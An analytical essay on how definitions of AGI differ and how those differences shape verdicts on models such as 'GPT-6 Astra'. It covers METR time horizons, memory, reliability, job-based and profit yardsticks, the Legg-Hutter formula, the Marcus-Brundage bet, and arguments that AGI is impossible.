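Even tests with long tasks mostly measure how well a person or machine would do a job when new to it, rather than after months of experience. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, so that people and machines can start them with little background, and compares the people who do them to new hires or freelancers.

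*A Definition of AGI* gives points for storing memories, and GPT-5 earned none. The memory tasks, such as carrying out a procedure when told its name, test whether a system keeps what it has been taught. They don't test whether it gets better with practice, which is a different ability.

People can score well on intelligence tests and learn new skills without being able to remember new events. After brain surgery in 1953, an American named Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he later scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. Over three days he also became much better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember practicing on the earlier days.

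AI memory systems in 2026 tend to have the opposite strengths. A common method is to save notes or summaries of earlier work and show them to the model later. The features that helped GPT-6 Astra with ARC-AGI-3 worked partly like this. Notes are enough for a client's name or a formatting rule, but they are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing that a client is about to cancel. The notes also don't change the model itself, so it improves only as far as the information in them allows.

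Evidence about work lasting weeks is mostly indirect. METR (2026) judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects of several weeks. It described the model misreading instructions and setting poor priorities, so memory may not have been the main problem.

Molaison's case suggests that a person can be intelligent without lasting memory for events. But he needed care for the rest of his life, so it is harder to argue that he had the general competence of other adults. An online essay, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), makes a similar point about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar could beat a professional over five games, but the essay argues that over 100 games in a month the professional would learn its habits and start winning. This argument is a good reason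 to include lasting learning in any definition that compares machines with working adults.

### Reliability

Most benchmarks report an average score, which is a poor guide to whether anyone can depend on the system. A student who gets 80% in an exam has shown ability, but a pharmacist who fills only 80% of prescriptions correctly is too unreliable for the job.

METR's time horizons come closer to measuring this. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

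*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that length a model still fails half the time, so METR also calculates horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

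These two figures are enough to work out the rest of GPT-5's curve, which has the form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's figures imply that b is about 0.8. The table also applies this value to a model with a 27-hour horizon. Only the first two GPT-5 figures in the table come from METR.

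| Chance of success | GPT-5 | A model with a 27-hour horizon and the same steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |
| 95% | About 4 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | About 6 minutes |

METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which makes the estimate of five hours plausible. The estimates in the bottom rows are much less certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier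 than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human completion times are uncertain too, because METR usually averages only the successful attempts, so people who failed a task don't affect its estimated length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons, but the rate at which they double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

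It also matters whether a model fails at random or always on the same tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can learn not to assign a model the tasks it always fails. Tasks with mixed results cause more trouble, because one success doesn't guarantee another.

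Models have shorter time horizons on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is therefore around two to four hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. They also succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models.

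Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% success. His ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's, compared with 26.7 hours extrapolated from METR's chart. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, and researchers may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, so the gap is probably exaggerated. Its direction is still believable, because METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

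Reliability may not be part of intelligence in the narrow sense, since a brilliant mathematician can be bad at checking her own arithmetic, but it is part of competence. A definition that compares machines with people should therefore require reliability, and researchers would have to measure how often people fail at the same tasks.

### Setting goals and pursuing them

Exams supply the questions, so they don't test whether a candidate can choose one worth asking. Few benchmarks test this, because someone would have to judge the candidate's question, and two judges might disagree.

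*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside guidance, from goal-directed behaviour, which includes both forming and achieving objectives. It quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Such a system can be very autonomous even if someone else sets all its goals.

Models seem to be weaker at deciding what is worth doing than at doing it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. On an open-ended research task in June, Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of its own success. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but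 thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The way developers train models probably explains part of this weakness. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a computer can check a program or a proof within seconds. It may take years to see whether a research direction was a good choice, so models have much less feedback to learn from.

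Most people couldn't design a useful test of AI either, so the models failed by the standard of experts. But ordinary adults use the skill of choosing a sensible aim all the time, such as when they decide whether a leaking roof matters more than an untidy garden. That skill belongs in a definition of general intelligence as much as planning does.

Having desires of one's own is different from being intelligent. A soldier who only follows orders may be highly intelligent, and an illness can take away a person's drive without affecting their reasoning. Developers also have good reasons to build systems with no projects of their own. Users may choose to give a capable system little freedom, which is partly why Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale.

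### Bodily skill

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The best argument for this is that physical disability doesn't make people less intelligent. Stephen Hawking did much of his work in physics when he could barely move, and nobody thought he needed working hands to count as generally intelligent.

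*A Definition of AGI* doesn't apply this principle consistently. It gives points for hearing, vision and moving a pointer on a screen. A deaf physicist would lose most of the points for hearing, though deafness doesn't reduce intelligence any more than paralysis does. Testing these abilities makes sense for describing what a machine can do, but lacking hearing doesn't make a machine unintelligent.

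In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) recalls the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that real intelligence requires a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly held that intelligent behaviour develops from interaction with the world. Stephen Hawking, who continued to work in physics after losing the use of his limbs, isn't a complete counterexample, because he had walked, rowed and carried things for about 20 years before his illness became severe. On this view, he had learned from his body what "heavy" and "behind" mean, and he kept that understanding.

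People born without limbs are a better answer, since they learn to talk and reason as others do. But they still have bodies that see, hear and feel, so their example doesn't show that a mind could develop without a body. If bodily experience matters because of what it teaches, though, researchers can test for that knowledge directly. In a modified coffee test, the machine could watch through a camera and give spoken directions to a person who did exactly what it said. It wouldn't need hands, but it would have to tell the person to take the lid off before adding the water and not to fill the cup so full that it spills.

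Bodily skill matters more to someone who wants to know when machines could do most jobs. For example, a hospital short of nurses needs help lifting patients, and a machine that only understands how to lift them can't provide it.

### Paid work as a rival yardstick

The main alternative to testing human-like abilities is to look at what people will pay for. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition doesn't require a list of abilities, because employers already decide which ones they need. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately study "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and don't offer their score as a forecast of automation.

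A cruder definition of AGI uses profit. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A profit threshold is convenient for a contract because profit is much easier to measure than intelligence.

An obvious objection to a profit threshold is that a narrow product can earn billions. A program that only chooses which advertisement to show can be worth more than many systems with broader abilities. Profit also depends on competition and pricing. If five companies released equally intelligent systems in the same week, they would probably cut their prices until none of them made much money. A company that gave its system away would never reach the threshold.

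Defenders of job-based tests can reply that jobs are better evidence than profits because they require many abilities at once. An office manager reads contracts, calms people down, remembers last year's budget and notices when an invoice looks odd. A machine that could replace people in hundreds of different jobs would be hard to dismiss as narrow.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests part of this idea with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the percentage of projects that pass.

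The best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%, in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%. Astra had already scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that learns unfamiliar games almost perfectly may still not produce work that clients would accept.

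This standard is higher than it may appear, because a different professional sets it for each of the 240 projects, and one person attempting them all would fail most. But the index omits much of what makes jobs difficult, including talking to clients, working with a team and staying employed after a project ends. A system could therefore do well without much of the social competence or lasting memory that most jobs require.

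Trials inside real organisations cover more of what these tests leave out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. The tasks came from one employer, so the sample is small, but that employer knew what good work looked like.

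Even success at all valuable work would be an odd definition of intelligence. In 1800, most American workers were farmers. Tractors and combine harvesters outperform people at most of what those farmers did, but a collection of farm machines isn't a general intelligence. Requiring a single system to do the work would exclude the collection, since no one machine does it all. The word "valuable" would still be a problem, because work usually becomes cheap once machines can do it. Whether a system counts as AGI could then depend on whether someone measured the value of the work before or after the system's release.

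Much intelligent activity is also unpaid. A grandfather who settles a quarrel between two children earns nothing, while a nursery worker may earn a good wage for doing the same thing. Paid work is excellent evidence of AI's effects on the economy and fairly good evidence of broad competence, but it can't define intelligence because prices change for too many unrelated reasons.

### Abilities that people lack

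A test built from human abilities also leaves out abilities that people lack. For example, it would not include reading 10,000 pages in a morning, because every human candidate would fail.

Some abilities of AI systems have no human equivalent. For example, a company can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time. OpenAI's researchers often have several agents working at once, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users use up to $23,000 of computing a day. A score for one copy on one task doesn't measure what such a group can do. A machine could therefore fail a human-based definition of AGI because of its poor memory and still have more effect on the world than any person who meets the definition.

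Joseph Chen considers existing definitions too centred on humans and proposes to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a more precise attempt in 2007. They define an agent's "universal intelligence" as how well it does, on average, in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

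- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that a computer could simulate. After each action, it gives the agent an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.
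- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Σ adds up the results for all the environments.

Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always gives the reward. This environment takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8. In the second, the rewarded button alternates, which takes 5 bits to describe and gives a weight of 1/32. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Agent A always presses left, so it gets all the reward in the first environment and half in the second. Agent B experiments until it finds the pattern, so it misses some reward at the start and gets 0.8 of the reward in the first environment and 0.9 in the second.

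A: 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.5 = 0.141

B: 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.9 = 0.128

Agent A scores higher without learning anything, because its habit happens to suit the environment with more weight. If we add a third environment, also of 3 bits, in which the right button is always rewarded, A gains nothing and stays at 0.141, while B gains another 0.1 and rises to 0.228. A fixed habit can succeed in a few environments, but over a wide enough range only an agent that learns will do well. This is the main attraction of the formula, which makes no reference to people, language or school.

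Nobody can compute this measure, because the sum has infinitely many terms and, as with Chollet's formula, there is no general way to find the shortest program. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one must rule out every shorter one. Some of those may run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which programs will stop. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so two researchers using different languages could rank the same agents differently. Legg and a colleague later estimated the measure by testing simple agents in a random sample of small programs, but such a sample leaves out most possible environments.

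The formula also gives little weight to much of what people want from AGI. A simulation of a family dinner would need an extremely long program, so its weight would be close to zero. An agent could therefore score very high and still be no help in settling a family argument.

### Consciousness and good values

Hardly any test-based definition requires a machine to be conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so researchers might never be able to tell whether a machine met a definition that required it. Morris and colleagues leave it out because they define AGI only by what a system can do.

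The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Someone who agrees with Searle can still use AGI as a name for competence, but would refuse to call the machine a mind. Subasioglu and Subasioglu expect consciousness to be part of what they call true intelligence, but leave it out of their levels of AGI because nobody can measure it.

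Definitions usually leave out good values because intelligent people can be wicked. A successful fraudster has to plan well and understand his victims. Leaving values out is also useful in practice because the definition then doesn't settle whether an intelligent machine is safe.

In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Geudens (2026) objects that a system isn't general if it can improve its plans but can't question the beliefs and goals behind them. The point about beliefs is convincing, and a good test of learning would cover it by giving the system a false assumption and then evidence against it. Goals are harder to test. An examiner can check whether a system reasons well enough to notice that two of its instructions conflict, but Geudens also wants it to recognise when a goal is unworthy. To mark that answer, the examiner would need to know which goals are worthy, and people have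 disagreed about that for thousands of years. Many people also keep the values they grew up with all their lives, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

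## How the yardstick decides whether AGI looks reached, distant or impossible

A definition of AGI is easier to meet if it leaves out bodies, lasting memory and good values, so the same machine can be AGI by one definition and far from it by another. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within two weeks some well-informed people had said that AGI was here, others that it had been here for years, and others that Astra fell well short of it.

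### One model, many verdicts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was more direct in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, as Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was Huang's second such declaration that year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

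Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The contract had previously required an expert panel to verify any claim that AGI had been reached.

Critics pointed to financial motives. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Hanna and Bender (2025) had already argued in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of the term mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. A motive doesn't make a claim false, and well-known sceptics have reputations to protect too. But such motives are a good reason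 to prefer a yardstick chosen before the results were known.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since the 1950s. It found that no test is generally accepted, and that many of them lacked direct evidence about Astra. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, for example, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

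The results Astra did have were uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with near-perfect scores in mathematics, unfamiliar games and hacking. The AGI Society's list also includes 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society warns against giving Astra credit for other systems' work. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in the same week, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra only helped put it into a form a computer could check.

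Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, a broad average of tests. That was the same score as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who called Astra AGI because of that score would have to call its predecessor AGI too.

Astra's scores hardly matter by the yardsticks other researchers applied. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He argues that language is a special task because a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of others. People can reason without language, since some patients who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't separate in the models.

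Joscha Bach, who helped found the field of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people and would learn and reason much better. Astra fails this test, but so does every person. Ben Goertzel used Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. That is a reasonable complaint about its creativity, but a machine limited to what Goertzel can do could still be as capable as most people.

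Economists have suggested looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, and companies want to borrow more to build for the boom. Both should push real rates up. Investors showed little sign of expecting such a boom, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). But interest rates measure expected growth, and a machine could match human abilities without making an economy grow quickly.

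| Yardstick | Evidence in autumn 2026 | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended command of language | Models had this years earlier | Yes, and so were they |
| Brockman's own judgement | "I do think we're there" | Yes |
| Learning unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | The test's makers don't claim so |
| Eight of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks | None done by early September, as far as Marcus knew | Not shown |
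| 100% on the AGI score | No published score | Unknown |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work | About 21% of projects on the Remote Labor Index | No |
| Learning better than people from less reading | Trained on a vast amount of text | No |
| Higher real interest rates | Little reaction | Investors don't expect an economic explosion |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. Evaluators could give Astra the tests behind the AGI score, and OpenAI could publish a result on GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the launch did not include one. But no new result could settle the dispute between Agüera y Arcas and Bach, who agree about what models can do but want "AGI" to mean different things.

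The Chinese article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (虎嗅网, 2026), whose title asks why people still won't call such a strong model AGI, argues that Astra can't be AGI because a real AGI would end the disagreement. It gives good reasons for doubt, including that the length of task Astra can handle falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The argument from disagreement is much weaker. Followers of John Searle would deny that any program understands anything, however well it performed, so no improvement in the machines would end the dispute entirely.

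### Ten tasks and a bet

The Marcus-Brundage tasks have an advantage over most of these yardsticks, because two people who disagreed about AI chose them together, long before Astra. Marcus and Brundage published their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI systems could do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he puts his chance of winning above about 91%.

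Marcus and Brundage expected four of the tasks of ordinary adults, two of experts, and four of only the most proficient people. In the order they list them, these are:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
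- **The most proficient people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. The tasks can't be divided among ten separate systems, but developers may adapt a system to a task at a reasonable cost. A panel of judges decides the outcome of the bet.

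A system that does eight of the ten must do at least two from the hardest group. Almost no one could meet this standard. The novelist Larry McMurtry won a Pulitzer for *Lonesome Dove* and shared an Oscar for the screenplay of *Brokeback Mountain*, so he would have had a better start than most. But he probably could not also have written 10,000 lines of bug-free code and a good legal brief.

Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a general intelligence has to pass, so their list is close to a sufficient test. We can therefore conclude little from a failure about whether a system is AGI, just as we could conclude little about McMurtry if he failed. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive but doubted that its success at games proved AGI, and added that as far as he knew no AI had yet done any of the ten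 tasks. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims, without offering a test, that AGI has arrived, but it isn't evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

It may also mean partly that nobody had tried. Under the bet's terms, the judges should not count a task as failed merely because no company has attempted it, but should ask whether it is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Two of the tasks already look close to being achieved. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it can learn new games, although the bet's wording is "almost any" video game and those in the test were small and slow. Its work on the Navier-Stokes proof is similar to the mathematics task, for which Marcus and Brundage suggested a standard of 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas.

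Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of changing the subject. It points out that he helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then answered Huang with a list that includes Nobel-worthy work. The list is indeed harder to satisfy than the definition. But the bet is older than the definition, and Astra had no published score on the definition, so Marcus didn't need the harder yardstick to doubt Huang's claim.

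### How wording moves a forecast

Forecasts of AGI also depend on the yardstick. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when the same would be true of every occupation. The table shows the combined answers.

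| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. A machine that can do everything a nurse does, including deciding what to do next, can do a nurse's job, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible.

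The order of the questions may partly explain the difference. Before researchers gave a date for all occupations, they considered several specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of difficulties that the words "every task" don't bring to mind. People may also take "task" to mean something short and well defined, like an exam question, and "occupation" to mean everything that happens at work.

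The researchers gave these answers in October 2023, before there were models that reason at length, so neither date is a good guide to current opinion. The gap between the dates is harder to dismiss, because earlier surveys found it too. It was 104 years in the 2022 survey, and a similar survey in 2016 also put the automation of all jobs many decades after the automation of all tasks. A newspaper could have used any of these surveys to report either that experts expected AGI within a lifetime or that they didn't, depending on whether it defined AGI by tasks or by jobs.

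More recent forecasts from two co-founders of Google DeepMind are much closer together, even though they use different standards. Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. In November 2026 he gave it a provisional 65% chance before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis's standard is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that he expected one within two to three years.

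Hassabis has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could check the result more quickly than a new discovery, because they already know the answer. The test would be hard to run cleanly, since a modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the theory. It is also another test that almost every human would fail. Einstein's colleagues had read much the same papers as he had, and nobody thinks they lacked general intelligence.

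Legg's standard requires a typical person's abilities and Hassabis's test requires Einstein's, but their predicted dates for AGI differ by only a year or two, probably because both expect fast progress. If machines improve quickly enough, they will meet the second standard soon after the first, so the choice between them matters less for a forecast. Researchers in the 2023 survey who expected slower progress could disagree more about the date.

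A forecaster can also choose a very narrow yardstick. The programmer Victor Taelin expected his company to have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical steps, as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection of graded forecasts, marks his forecast as false. By his definition AGI had surely arrived by November 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed such a check, but hardly anyone would accept that definition. The collection grades Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "mostly false", and notes that the uneven abilities of AI made the claim difficult to grade.

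### Whether human behaviour is too complex to model

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible. They reason that computers can only carry out mathematics, so a machine with human-level intelligence would need a mathematical model of whatever produces that intelligence, whether engineers write the model or a neural network learns it from examples. Human intelligence comes from the brain, and social behaviour from many brains that affect one another. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can model such systems well enough to reproduce what they do.

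Mathematics handles simple systems such as dice well. Someone who records 10,000 rolls of a die can describe the next 10,000 very accurately, because the die doesn't change and has only six results. Conversation between friends is harder to predict, because they may invent a joke on Monday that changes the meaning of a remark on Friday, and no record of their earlier conversations contains that joke. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that past conversations can never be a representative sample of future ones, and that a machine that learns from them will therefore eventually fail.

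They are right that nobody can predict a friendship in this way, but people still have friends. To reply sensibly to a new joke, a person only needs to notice what has changed and respond, which is much easier than predicting the joke. Likewise, a sailor can cope with a storm that no forecaster predicted. They would need to show that no computer program can adapt in this way, and the difficulty of predicting complex systems doesn't show that.

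Machines have also done better at conversation than the argument suggests. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test without being given the judges' messages in advance. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that five minutes is too short, and that a machine would fail over months as the shared history grew. That may well be true of current systems, whose long-term memory is poor. But it is a prediction about how long a machine can sustain a conversation, and researchers could test it.

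The conclusion depends on defining AGI as a machine that can cope with everything people cope with, including each other, by reproducing the system behind human behaviour. It doesn't follow under the definition of Morris and colleagues, which requires only that a system can do most non-physical tasks, however it works. If a definition includes years of social life, the argument identifies something that may be very hard to achieve, but doesn't prove it impossible.

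### Whether learning it would take too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, so a machine could think in principle. But they argue, with a formal proof, that nobody could make such a machine by training it on human behaviour, because the training would take an impossible amount of time.

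They imagine an engineer under ideal conditions, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. She is looking for a program, A, that meets a very low standard. In slightly simplified notation:

P(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

- s is a situation, such as a question from a stranger.
- B is the set of all the behaviours that the program could produce, and |B| is how many there are.
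- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation.
- A(s) is what the program does there, and P is the probability that this is human-like.
- ε (epsilon) is a small margin.

If four replies are possible and one is human-like, a program that guesses is right 25% of the time. The engineer's program only has to do slightly better, perhaps 26%. It also has to be shorter than some fixed length, so it can't store a reply for every situation.

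The proof assumes that a fast method for finding such programs exists, then shows that it would also solve a second problem. In that problem, someone receives a source of examples and must decide whether some short program fits them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The engineer could run the fast method, try the resulting program on new examples, and answer "perfect" if it beat chance. But the second problem is NP-hard, so a fast way to solve it would also solve thousands of other problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The fast method for learning human behaviour therefore almost certainly doesn't exist.

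In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out that this argument relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible source, but human behaviour is only one source, and it may be much easier to learn from than the hardest ones. For example, a random 40-digit password is practically impossible to guess, but most people can guess the word that follows "once upon a".

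Repairing the proof would require showing that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy thinks this would take a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has, and would have to allow for inductive bias, the tendency of any learning system to prefer some patterns to others. A system whose biases happen to suit human language could learn it quickly and still be very bad at passwords.

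His objection seems to defeat the theorem as a proof about people. The success of language models alone doesn't refute the theorem, because it describes how the computation required grows as situations become more complicated, and a method can succeed in simpler situations and fail in more complicated ones. But models already predict what people will write far better than chance, which makes it hard to believe that human behaviour resembles a random password.

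In this argument, AGI means behaving like a person in all situations, having learned from examples of what people do. Even if Guerzhoy were wrong, the result wouldn't apply to a definition based on paid work or mathematics. A machine can learn to write correct programs by trying many and keeping those that run, and a proof checker accepts valid steps whether or not a person would have taken them.

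### Whether humans are general

A third argument is that machines can become extremely capable, but that "general" is the wrong word for this. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, argues that people are specialists in what evolution required of them and seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but cheap programs beat him easily. He is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

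Hassabis and Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means doing well in every environment a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Hassabis, who called brains "in fact extremely general", makes the weaker claim that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute.

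Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of ability, because their time, memory and attention are limited. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no based on the answers to 60 yes-or-no questions has to cover 2⁶⁰ combinations of answers. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store its result for every combination, which takes about 10¹⁸ bits. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, and at ten bits each it could hold about a thousandth of that. Nearly all of these rules are therefore beyond any human.

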